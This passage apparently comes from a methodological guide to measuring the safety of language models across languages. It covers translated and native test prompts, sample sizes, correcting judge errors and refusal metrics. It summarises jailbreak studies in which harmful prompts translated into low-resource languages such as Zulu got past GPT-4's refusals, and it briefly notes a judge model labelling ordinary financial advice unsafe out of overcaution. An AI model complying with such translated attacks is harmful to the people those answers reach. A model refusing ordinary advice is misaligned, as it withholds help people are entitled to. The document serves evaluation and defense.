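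Ning and colleagues put much more work into LinguaSafe, which has 45,000 entries in 12 languages, from English and Russian to Malay and Bengali, and mixes translated, adapted and native text. For the adapted part, a program or language model translates each English prompt. A model then grades the translation on accuracy, local fit and whether it keeps the harmful intent, and a model rewrites the versions that score too low. Human annotators review the output. In samples, this process cut the error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. An error rate of 12% is still high for a safety test, because if 3% of answers are unsafe, there are four faulty prompts for every unsafe answer.

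Prompts originally written in the target language can cover harms that no English set includes. The Aya red-teaming dataset, which *XL-SafetyBench* discusses, contains harmful prompts that people wrote directly in eight languages and labeled as "global" or "local". *BabelSafe* (2026) instead took risk categories from 17 regional AI regulations and guidelines and built 51,000 examples in 13 language settings, with Canadian French separate from French. What counts as harmful differs from place to place, so these sets need local labels as well as local wording.

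Native text has its own selection problem. Ning and colleagues collected theirs from forums and social media and used two guard classifiers to pick out the harmful posts. If those classifiers miss a type of abuse in Serbian, the test set will omit it and could make a model look safer in Serbian than it is.

Native prompts also make it harder to compare languages, because the requests differ as well as the language. Suppose a model has an unsafe-response rate of 3% on native English prompts and 6% on native Swahili prompts. The developer can separate the two effects by translating each set into the other language and testing all four combinations. If the English prompts give 4% when translated into Swahili, and the Swahili prompts give 5% when translated into English, then changing the language adds 1 percentage point and changing the requests adds 2.

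Only real messages have the site's own case mix, but harmful requests are rare in them. If 1% of messages are harmful, the clinic would have to review 100,000 messages to find 1,000 harmful ones. The messages are also private, and a service that has not launched has none.

| Source of prompts | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | The same requests in every language, at any scale | Accuracy, especially in low-resource languages; local harms |
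| Professional translation | The same requests, with their meaning | Local harms; the way users really type |
| Cultural adaptation | The type of harm, in a local form | Exact equivalence with the English prompt |
| Writing by native speakers | Local harms and natural wording | Direct comparison with English; usually size |
| Real traffic | The site's own case mix and wording | Rare harms; privacy; direct comparison with English |

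The clinic probably needs a mixture of sources. A professionally translated set would allow a comparison with English, and Swahili speakers could add prompts about local medicines and customs. The clinic could use even a small sample of real messages to decide how to weight the topics. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests about overdoses and 2% of the others. If overdoses make up a tenth of the harmful requests in the test set, the overall rate is 2.8%, but the clinic should expect 6% if they make up half of the harmful requests that patients send.

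### When better measurement makes a model worse

Hospitals have a similar problem when they measure a predictor differently. One hospital weighs its patients, while another asks them what they weigh. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated what happens when a model built with one kind of measurement meets another. They kept the patients and the disease the same and changed only the amount of random error in the measurement. These are their average results for a model with one predictor:

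| Measurement at the new site | c-statistic in development | c-statistic at the new site | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less precise | 0.745 | 0.655 | 0.38 |
| Equally precise | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.00 |
| More precise | 0.655 | 0.745 | 3.11 |

In the last row, surprisingly, the better measurement improved the ranking of patients but made calibration much worse. Random error in self-reported weights makes the relationship between weight and disease look weaker, so a model built on them gives weight too small a coefficient. When the model receives accurate weights, its predictions stay too close to the average. With a slope of 3.11 and an intercept of 0, patients with a predicted risk of 62% would have an actual risk of about 82%. Consistent measurement is therefore more important than precise measurement.

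For a guard classifier, the message text is the predictor. Professional translators write correct, standard Swahili, while patients type in a hurry, abbreviate and mix in English. By analogy with the clinical simulations, a classifier trained on messy text might rank clean test prompts very well but give them scores too close to the middle. A classifier that looks well calibrated on clean prompts might give overconfident scores on real patients' messages. A developer would have to check both predictions on its own classifier.

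*Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* (Luijken, Song and Groenwold, 2022) suggests a way to estimate, before a model goes into use, how differences in measurement will affect its performance. The researcher identifies a predictor that people will measure differently in practice, finds out from earlier studies how large the difference usually is, and simulates its effect. The paper's example is a diabetes model that researchers validated with measured height and weight but that clinics would use with patients' own reports. A developer could easily do something similar for Swahili by asking native speakers to retype 200 of the clean prompts as they would text them to a friend, then running both versions.

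### Checking the prompts

The main risk is a prompt that no longer asks for what its label says. *MrGuard* (2025), which presents a multilingual guard classifier, uses a simple scale for this. A translation scores 0 if the safety label no longer fits, 1 if the label fits but the meaning has changed, and 2 if both survive. The following procedure builds on that scale:

1. Write each harmful prompt together with a harmless one that uses similar words. "How many of these tablets would kill someone without leaving a trace?" might go with "How many of these tablets can I safely take in a day?" LinguaSafe includes harmless prompts that look risky for the same reason, to catch models that refuse too much.
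2. Have a native speaker who did not translate the prompts read them without the English and write down what each one asks for. Comparing that with the original shows mistakes that a reader who already knows the meaning might overlook.
3. Score every translation from 0 to 2. Correct the ones that score 0 or 1 and have someone else read them again. The harmless prompts need the same review, because a mistranslation can make them harmful.
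4. If a prompt can't be corrected, remove it and its partner from every language, so that the sets still match. Keep a count of the removals.
5. Finish all of this before running the model. Someone who has seen the answers will be tempted to look for translation errors only in the prompts that went badly.

A prompt can score 2 and still sound unlike anything a local person would write, so reviewers should also note whether a user would plausibly send it. The developer can then report results with and without the implausible prompts.

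### How many prompts

Medical statisticians usually count events rather than patients, because a study of 10,000 patients in which five die provides little information about death. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes drawn repeatedly from a large dataset, and recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, describe the usual rule as 100 events and 100 non-events to estimate the c-statistic and calibration slope, and 200 of each to draw a calibration curve.

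What counts as an event depends on what the developer is testing. For a guard classifier, it is a harmful message, so 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts meet the rule. For the chat model, it is an unsafe answer, which is much rarer. If 3% of answers are unsafe, 315 prompts yield about 9 events, and getting 100 events takes about 3,300 prompts.

| Benchmark | Languages | Prompts per language | How the prompts were made | Unsafe answers expected at 3% |
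|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 10 | 315 | Translation by native speakers | 9 |
| XSafety | 10 | 2,800 | Machine translation, proofread twice | 84 |
| M-ALERT | 5 | About 15,000 | Best of three machine translations | About 450 |
| LinguaSafe | 12 | About 3,750 on average | Native, translated and adapted text | At most 110, as some prompts are harmless |

Riley and colleagues consider the rule only a starting point because it ignores the particular model and setting. They simulated 100 validation studies, each with 100 patients and about 43 events, of a COVID-19 model whose predicted risks were exactly right. Among patients with a predicted risk of about 90%, the observed risk ranged from roughly 60% to 100%. Many of these studies would therefore have made the model look poorly calibrated. In *External validation of clinical prediction models* (2021), Snell, Archer and colleagues also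 found that sample sizes based on simulation were more reliable than rules of thumb.

Riley and colleagues instead recommend starting from the precision the researcher wants. The researcher picks the performance measures, guesses their true values from earlier studies, decides how wide each confidence interval may be, and calculates how many patients each measure requires. The largest number is the study's minimum sample size. For a model that predicts back pain from brain scans and other measurements, the four calculations gave 184, 235, 258 and 886 patients, so the study needs at least 886. Because the guesses may be wrong, Riley and colleagues repeat the calculation with less favorable ones.

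For a simple rate, the calculation fits on one line. If p is the expected rate and d is the acceptable error on either side, the number of prompts for a 95% confidence interval is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

Estimating a rate of 3% to within 1 percentage point takes 1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.01², or about 1,120 prompts. If the true rate is 6%, the same precision takes about 2,170. Over-refusal needs its own calculation. Estimating a rate of 8% to within 2 points takes about 710 harmless prompts.

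Comparing two languages takes a different formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each language needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Distinguishing a 3% rate from a 6% rate takes about 750 prompts per language. With MultiJail's 315 prompts, the chance of detecting that difference is only about 45%. XSafety's 2,800 prompts are more than enough for the overall comparison, but with its 200 prompts for a single safety issue, the chance is about 30%.

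The formula treats the two sets of prompts as unrelated. If the prompts are translations of each other, the number needed depends on how often the same ones fail in both languages. Telling a 3% failure rate from a 6% one takes about 260 pairs if every prompt that fails in English also fails in Swahili, and about 780 if no prompt fails in both. A small pilot study would roughly estimate the overlap.

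Failing to detect a difference also doesn't show that the AI is equally safe in two languages, since a small enough study will usually miss a real difference. The clinic wants to know whether the failure rate in Swahili is at most 2 percentage points higher than in English. It should calculate a confidence interval for the Swahili rate minus the English rate and check that the whole interval lies below 2 points. If both true rates are 3%, the clinic needs about 1,140 prompts per language for an 80% chance of passing that check.

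### No failures, and repeated runs

If a model gives no harmful answers in a test, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, at 95% confidence. With 315 prompts, that limit is about 0.95%, or nearly one harmful answer in 100. The same rule applies to translation checks, so a reviewer who finds no mistakes in 100 prompts has shown only that the error rate is probably below 3%.

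A test with no harmful answers can be good evidence for a lower rate of harm when the harm in question is common. Kaur compares a rate of 1% with a rate of 0.5%, using 520 prompts. If no answers are harmful, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. If one answer is harmful, the odds still fall by a factor of about 7, because a rate of 1% would produce five on average. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, however, a test with no harmful answers lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

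Running the same prompts again looks like a cheap way to get a bigger sample. But if a model refuses a request once, it will probably refuse it the next time, so the second answer adds little. Statisticians measure this with the within-prompt correlation, ρ, which is 0 if repeated answers to a prompt are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With m runs of each prompt, the number of independent answers that the data are worth is approximately

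total answers / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Ten runs of 315 prompts give 3,150 answers. If the correlation ρ between answers to the same prompt is 0.8, they provide as much information as 3,150 / 8.2, or about 384, independent answers. The developer could get about the same information by adding 69 new prompts to a single run. More runs hardly help, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 394 independent answers. If ρ is 0.2, ten runs are equivalent to 1,125, so it makes sense to estimate the correlation from a few runs before deciding whether to do more.

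Prompts that share a template have the same problem. Kaur calculates that if each template has 25 variations with a correlation of 0.1, the set's effective size is 29% of the number of prompts. The formula is an approximation, so Kaur advises against using the reduced number to calculate an exact confidence interval and recommends a model that accounts for the correlation directly.

Repeated runs still help measure how much a model's answers vary by chance. Friedrich and colleagues report that the model QwQ gave safe answers about 97% of the time in each language, but that its answers had the same safety label in all five languages for only 89% of prompts. They see this as evidence that its safety behavior differs between languages. That may well be true, but they let the model choose its words partly at random, so some labels would probably have changed if they had asked twice in English.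 A second English run would show how much of the 11% disagreement comes from language rather than chance.

### Statistical power in current practice

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a real difference. Kaur calculated it for eight widely used safety test sets, assuming that one model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and a newer one to 0.5%. None of the eight reached the usual target of 80%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. AdvBench and HarmBench, the two best known, had 22.6% and 18.7%. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model to test only for an improvement, or about 4,700 to test for a change in either direction.

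These figures depend on the assumed harm rate. At 8%, half of the sets have enough power to detect a halving. The two extremes are also unlike the other sets, since the XSTest prompts are harmless and measure over-refusal, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The figures also concern comparisons between models, which need more data than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. If a model's true rate is 1%, a tester needs only 299 prompts to bring the chance of a perfect score below 5%, and seven of the eight sets have that many. At a true rate of 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 prompts, and none of the sets has that many.

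Low power would be less of a problem if readers could calculate the uncertainty themselves. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from leading AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful answers and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly repeated or similar prompts were correlated.

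## Checking the judge in each language

The sample sizes above assume that every label is correct, but the judge makes mistakes, and it may make more in some languages than in others. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 3% of prompts in English and 6% in Swahili. Suppose also that the judge catches 95% of the unsafe answers in English but only half of them in Swahili, and wrongly flags 2% of the safe answers in both languages. Out of 1,000 answers in each language, it would flag about 48 in English and 49 in Swahili, so the twofold difference in unsafe answers would almost disappear.

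A judge's errors can also create an apparent difference between languages. If 3% of answers are truly unsafe in both Swahili and English, but the judge wrongly flags 6% of safe answers in Swahili and 2% in English, the measured rates will be 8.7% for Swahili and 4.8% for English.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. A judge's sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe answers it passes. A developer has to estimate both at every site by having people label some of the answers the judge labeled.

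A judge's false alarms and misses rarely cancel out. *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a defense for models that take audio input, compared a judge with human raters on 500 answers. The judge wrongly flagged 43 answers as unsafe and missed 3 unsafe ones, so its unsafe-response rate was 8 percentage points too high. In all 43 cases, the model had refused and then added something harmless, such as an explanation of the danger. A judge like this would overstate the rate most in languages where models explain their refusals at length.

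### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. Let θ be the true unsafe-response rate, p the share of answers that the judge flags, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The flagged answers are the unsafe ones that it catches plus the safe ones that it wrongly flags:

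p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

As an invented example, suppose the judge flags 10% of answers in both English and Swahili. Its specificity is 0.98 in both languages, but its sensitivity is 0.95 in English and 0.60 in Swahili. The corrected rates are

English: (0.10 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.93 = 8.6%

Swahili: (0.10 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.58 = 13.8%.

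The raw rate is too high in English because false alarms outnumber misses, and too low in Swahili because the reverse is true. A developer who used the judge's English sensitivity for Swahili would estimate 8.6% for both languages.

The corrected rate is less certain than the raw one, because the sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. Its variance is approximately

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

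where n is the number of test answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe answers that people have labeled. With 500 test answers and 100 human labels per class, the 95% margins are 3.9 percentage points in English and 6.5 in Swahili. The intervals, 4.7% to 12.5% and 7.3% to 20.3%, overlap. Overlap alone doesn't settle whether two rates differ, but the interval for the difference, 5.2 points plus or minus 7.6, also includes zero. The developer therefore can't yet tell whether the model is less safe in Swahili.

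A weakness of the formula with small samples is that if the judge happens to label all 100 safe answers correctly, the formula uses a specificity of exactly 100%. Lee and colleagues therefore add one correct and one incorrect label to each class before calculating the interval, and make a similar adjustment for the test answers. In their simulations of a judge with error rates of 10% and 30%, these intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates.

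### Dividing the human labels

Human labels are expensive, so it matters which answers people label. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot, with perhaps ten answers in each class, and then approximately this ratio:

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − Sp) / (1 − Se)]

With 200 labels per language, the rule in this example assigns 170 to safe answers and 30 to unsafe ones in English, and 134 and 66 in Swahili. Safe answers get more of the labels because they are so common that a small error in the specificity changes the result a lot. The rule assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1, so it is only rough for Swahili. The gain here is small anyway, as the margins shrink from 3.9 to 3.6 points in English and from 6.5 to 6.4 in Swahili.

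Nobody knows which answers are unsafe until someone has read them, so raters need to read a sample of both the answers the judge flagged and those it didn't. If they read only flagged answers, they would find none of the unsafe answers the judge missed, and its sensitivity would appear to be 100%. The developer then has to weight the results by how many answers each sampled answer represents. Suppose the judge flags 50 of 500 Swahili answers. Raters read all 50 and find 41 unsafe, then read a random 150 of the other 450 and find 9 more. Each of those 150 answers represents three, so the judge missed about 27 unsafe answers, and its sensitivity is about 41/68, or 60%. Without the weighting, it would appear to be 41/50, or 82%.

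The same labels give the unsafe-response rate directly. It is 68 of 500, or 13.6%, with a margin of about 4 points, which is smaller than the correction's margin with the same number of labels. The correction is more useful when a developer wants to reuse old labels, for example to test an updated model. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if the share of unsafe answers has changed, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not. That condition may not hold when the model changes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that safety judges validated on one model's answers did worse on answers from other models.

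Sometimes the judge isn't worth using. If the developer ignored it and had people label 200 randomly chosen answers in each language, the margins would be 3.9 points in English and 4.8 in Swahili. Even with unlimited judge labels, the correction would only reduce the Swahili margin to 4.7. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and below 85%, the correction can't beat the same number of human labels alone at any unsafe-response rate. If the true rate is 3%, both need to be about 97%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges against human votes between chatbot answers, and none was good enough, although one was good enough on another benchmark. For rare harms in a language that the judge handles badly, the developer should probably spend the money on human raters instead.

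### How well judges do in other languages

Researchers often don't check a judge in the languages it scores. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used a judge for several languages or for a low-resource one. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language. But one paper built a judge for five languages and checked it against human ratings only in English. Eight papers reported no check, and three of those used the judge for low-resource languages. The review also describes a study of judges in 25 languages that found an average kappa of only about 0.3, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

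Judges that only separate safe from unsafe answers seem to do better than that. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports a kappa with human raters of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) found 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 in text that mixes the two. It concludes that agreement is no worse outside English, but a study with one rater and 185 answers could easily have missed a real decline.

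These languages all have a lot of text or many speakers, so we may not learn much about Hausa or Amharic from them. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) had three native speakers label each of 1,500 answers in six African languages. Agreement between the judge and the raters was lower in languages with fewer resources and in less commonly supported scripts.

Raw percent agreement can be misleading. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) reports that two judges agreed with people on about 93% of 3,840 answers in ten languages. The invented Swahili judge above would also agree with people on 93% of answers, even though it misses 40% of the unsafe ones. Its kappa would be 0.66, close to the 0.64 that *IndicSafe* (2026) found across its languages for a judge with four labels. A study should therefore report sensitivity and specificity for each language.

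Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges the same answers in English and five translations. For advice in areas such as finance, one judge's safety labels matched across languages 99% of the time, but agreement beyond chance was only 0.09 because nearly every answer got the same label. The judges also disagreed with each other within English: Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the advice unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges labeled less of it unsafe. Because this disagreement occurs even in English, improving the judges' command of other languages would not fix it, but a clearer definition of "unsafe" might.

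The choice of judge can also change the gap between languages. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 to label one model's answers to the MultiJail prompts, 315 per language. GPT-4o labeled 9 answers unsafe in English and 34 in Korean, while Claude labeled 8 and 49. In Swahili, the two judges nearly agreed on the number of unsafe answers (129 and 133) but not on the number of invalid ones (94 and 71). The developer's treatment of invalid answers affects the unsafe-response rate even more. By GPT-4o's labels, excluding invalid answers from the total raises the Swahili rate from 41% to 58%. Lee and colleagues extend the correction to three or more labels, such as safe, unsafe and invalid, by replacing sensitivity and specificity with a table of how often the judge gives each label to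 each true class.

Researchers found two other biases in studies of answer quality, so these may not carry over to safety labels. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, tested whether judges prefer text that sounds translated. In 30 languages, they had GPT-4o choose between a human-written text and the same text after machine translation into another language and back. They ran each pair in both orders and counted only consistent choices. GPT-4o's preference for the translated version was small in well-resourced languages and much larger in low-resource ones. A model that writes Swahili like translated English might therefore score better than one that writes it naturally.

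*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on picking the correct one of two answers to exam questions in 15 languages. When both answers were in the same language, accuracy was highest in European languages and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of the judges did little better than chance. The gaps were larger in subjects such as psychology and business than in mathematics. When only one answer was in English, most judges favored it. This may be partly because models favor text that is more predictable to them, but predictability did not fully explain the preference.

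A developer should therefore have the judge label each answer separately, and never ask it whether the English or the Swahili answer is safer. The human-labeled sample should include both naturally written Swahili and text that sounds translated. More broadly, the review recommends validating the judge in every language, keeping people involved, checking whether a simpler measure would work as well, and considering culture and subject matter in addition to language. It also recommends reporting confidence intervals and using more than one judge.

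### When human raters disagree

The correction treats the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that raters agree, or that a rule fixed in advance settles their disagreements. Akinode and colleagues used the majority label and dropped answers when all three raters gave different labels.

Dropping every disputed answer would make the judge look better than it is, because answers that raters disagree on are probably also hard for the judge. Suppose all three raters call 60 answers unsafe, and the judge catches 57 of them. Another 40 are unsafe by two votes to one, and the judge catches 12 of those. Dropping the disputed answers would raise its measured sensitivity from 69% to 95%.

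Some disagreements between raters are mistakes or come from a vague guideline, and the developer can then clarify the guideline and have people label the disputed answers again. In the government joint test, Vij and colleagues noticed that annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and the group added a "not applicable" label for answers that didn't fit. If raters disagree because their norms differ, the developer should keep the individual votes, because a majority vote hides the disagreement.

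It helps to calculate the corrected rate twice, once counting an answer as unsafe if any rater says so and once only if all raters do. If the rate meets the clinic's 5% limit under only one of these definitions, the clinic has to decide which one it meant.

### When the correction fails

The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, a quantity called Youden's index, or J. If J is 0, the judge flags safe and unsafe answers at the same rate, so its labels contain no information about the true rate. If J is close to 0, the division magnifies small errors. At a J of 0.15, an error of 1 percentage point in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by 6.7 points.

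*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can reverse their ranking. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, but one judge had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. After correction with one shared set of error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points worse, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points worse. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points worse to 53 points better. Sharing error rates between two languages could reverse a comparison in the same way.

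Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. For a comparison of languages, this means reporting J for each language. However, similar values of J don't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the data were consistent with no difference in J, yet the shared correction produced a clear gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

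Fiedler had better results with a method called PPI++:

θ = human rate in the labeled sample + λ × (judge's rate in the test set − judge's rate in the labeled sample)

The labeled sample has to come from the model and language under test. The weight λ shrinks toward 0 as the judge gets worse, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. In the biology example, the PPI++ estimate had the right direction, but the difference was about 14 points instead of 4.8.

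The correction can also give a negative rate when the judge flags fewer answers than its false-alarm rate predicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, which is reasonable as long as nobody takes the zero as proof that there were no cases. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in one batch of conversations with agents that handle transactions, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects that no correction based only on the judge's flags could have found.

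People should therefore always read some of the answers that the judge passed. If the confidence interval for J in Swahili comes close to 0, the clinic should stop using the judge for that language and report the rate from human labels, even if the small sample supports only a weaker claim.

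## Measuring refusals across languages

When a model doesn't refuse a harmful request, its answer may still be harmless, and in low-resource languages it is often nonsense. The refusal rate can therefore fall steeply in a new language while the unsafe-response rate hardly changes.

### Why a refusal rate alone misleads

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 100 harmful prompts in English and the same prompts in Somali, which has 15 to 20 million native speakers. The prompts came from AdvBench and HarmBench, and Dahir, a native Somali speaker, checked the translations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the answers into refusals, answers that complied at least partly, and unclear answers, which were empty, incoherent, off-topic or in an unrelated language.

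| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Complied, English | Complied, Somali | Unclear, Somali | Complied, as a share of clear Somali answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 0% | 12% | 81% | 63% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% | 17% | 4% | 91% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 4% | 71% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 0% | 10% | 30% | 14% |

All four models refused far fewer harmful requests in Somali than in English, which makes them look much less safe if refusals are the only measure. However, unusable text replaced most of the missing refusals. Aya complied with fewer harmful requests in Somali than in English, and Qwen complied with the same number. Among the 30 Somali answers that did comply, Dahir found only nine coherent Somali passages, all from Gemma.

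Unclear answers are not evidence of safety either. If a later version of Llama wrote good Somali, its 81 unclear answers could become refusals or harmful answers. With its other answers unchanged, its unsafe-response rate could be anywhere from 12% to 93%.

The over-refusal rate can mislead in the same way. Dahir also tried 50 harmless Somali prompts and labeled the answers by hand. Llama refused none of them, but only 6% of its answers were on topic and 2% were helpful. Aya refused 34% of the harmless prompts but only 5% of the harmful ones, so its refusals in Somali had little to do with harm.

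### What to report for each site

For harmful requests, the developer should report the number of refusals, safe answers without a refusal, harmful answers and unclear answers. For harmless requests, it should report the number of helpful answers, refusals and unclear answers. The unsafe-response rate is the share of all harmful requests that received a harmful answer, but the developer should also report the rate among clear answers, as in the last column above. It should label the language of each answer separately, because a harmful English answer to a Swahili question is still harmful to anyone who reads both languages.

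Refusals are also easier to label than harm. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges' labels with human labels on 185 answers. Both judges agreed with people more often about refusals than about unsafe compliance. A study's refusal rate can therefore be trustworthy when its unsafe-response rate is much less so, which is another reason to report the two separately.

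The same study also tested requests that mix languages, by translating either the words that ask for something or the words that describe the harmful act and leaving the rest in English. For Mistral Small 4, the refusal rate differed by 13.7 percentage points (95% interval 8.4 to 18.9) depending on which part was in Spanish. For GPT-5.4-mini, the estimated differences were below 2 points. Results from pure Swahili and pure English might therefore not predict how a model responds when patients in Mombasa use both in one message, so a site where people mix languages needs its own test.

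Each rate needs an interval, and the usual formula works badly for rates near 0% or 100%. In the MultiJail test of ChatGPT by Deng and colleagues, 0.63% of English answers were unsafe, or 2 of 315. The usual 95% interval would run from −0.2% to 1.5%, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96. For 2 of 315 answers, the formula gives an interval of 0.2% to 2.3%. For the 12 Somali answers in which Llama complied, it gives 7% to 20%.

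When the same prompts exist in two languages, the developer should compare the responses pair by pair. Gemma refused 40 prompts in English but not in Somali, and none the other way around. McNemar's test uses only these mismatched pairs. If language made no difference, each mismatch would be equally likely to go either way, so the chance of all 40 going the same way would be 2 × 0.5⁴⁰, or about 2 in a trillion. Dahir estimates the gap in refusal rates at 40 points, with an interval from 31 to 50.

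### The 2023 studies

Three studies from October 2023 made the problem widely known. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put the 520 AdvBench prompts into 12 languages. They gave them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated the answers back into English and had people label them. In English, fewer than 1% of the answers were harmful. The four low-resource languages did much worse:

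| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear | Harmful share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% | 76% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% | 49% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% | 86% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% | 47% |

The study's best-known figure, 79%, counts a prompt as a success if any of the four languages produced a harmful answer. This reasonably measures the risk from an attacker who tries all four, but someone who speaks only Zulu would face the 53% rate. The any-language rate was 22% for four languages with a moderate amount of text and 11% for four with a lot.

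The order of the languages also depends on how one treats unclear answers. Zulu has the highest rate among all answers, but Hmong has the highest among clear ones. Some unclear answers came from misunderstandings, as when GPT-4 interpreted a request for a hacking "script" as being about a play. Yong and colleagues did not determine whether the translation or the model caused these misunderstandings, and they recommended repeating the work with human translations.

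Deng and colleagues, who used human translations, found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 each gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time in English. ChatGPT's average was 4.3% in high-resource languages and 14.9% in low-resource ones, while GPT-4's was 3.6% and 10.2%. They conclude that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to encounter harmful content as speakers of high-resource languages.

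For ChatGPT, that conclusion depends heavily on Bengali, where the unsafe-response rate was 28.3%. The other two low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, averaged about 8%, below the 11.3% average for the medium-resource group. GPT-4 fits the pattern better, with an average of about 9% for Swahili and Javanese and 4.1% for the medium-resource languages. The amount of training text available in a language is only a rough guide to risk, so a developer who needs the rate for a particular language has to measure it directly.

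Wang and colleagues tested four models on XSafety:

| Model | English | Average of other languages | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.0% | 15.9% | 37.4% |
| PaLM-2 | 10.3% | 18.7% | 21.9% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 14.6% | 23.6% | Not supported |
| Vicuna | 6.0% | 33.4% | 81.6% |

The Llama-2-Chat average also leaves out Arabic, which that model did not support. ChatGPT judged the answers after Google Translate had translated them into English. People checked 1,400 of its labels and found 88.5% correct, so differences of a few percentage points between languages could come from ChatGPT's labeling errors.

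The prompts and the labeling also affect the measured rates. Deng and colleagues found unsafe-response rates of 2.2% in Chinese and 28.3% in Bengali for ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues tested the same version on XSafety and found rates of 8.1% and 37.4%. Both studies still found a large gap between English and Bengali.

These figures are out of date. The strongest commercial models now refuse far more reliably in low-resource languages than GPT-4 did in 2023, but many small models that people can run themselves still do badly, so the size of the gap between languages depends heavily on which model a site uses.

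### The government institutes' joint test

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, January 2026) describes a joint test by government AI institutes of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. The main results relied on people rather than an automated judge. The Japanese team says the exercise ran up to February 2025, so both models are old by current standards. The paper reports results for "Model A" and "Model B" without identifying which is which.

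The full set had 699 prompts:

- 400 from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, split equally between privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime
- 48 from AnswerCarefully, a Japanese dataset, about private or sensitive information
- 251 from CyberSecEval, a security benchmark, that try to trick the model into ignoring its instructions

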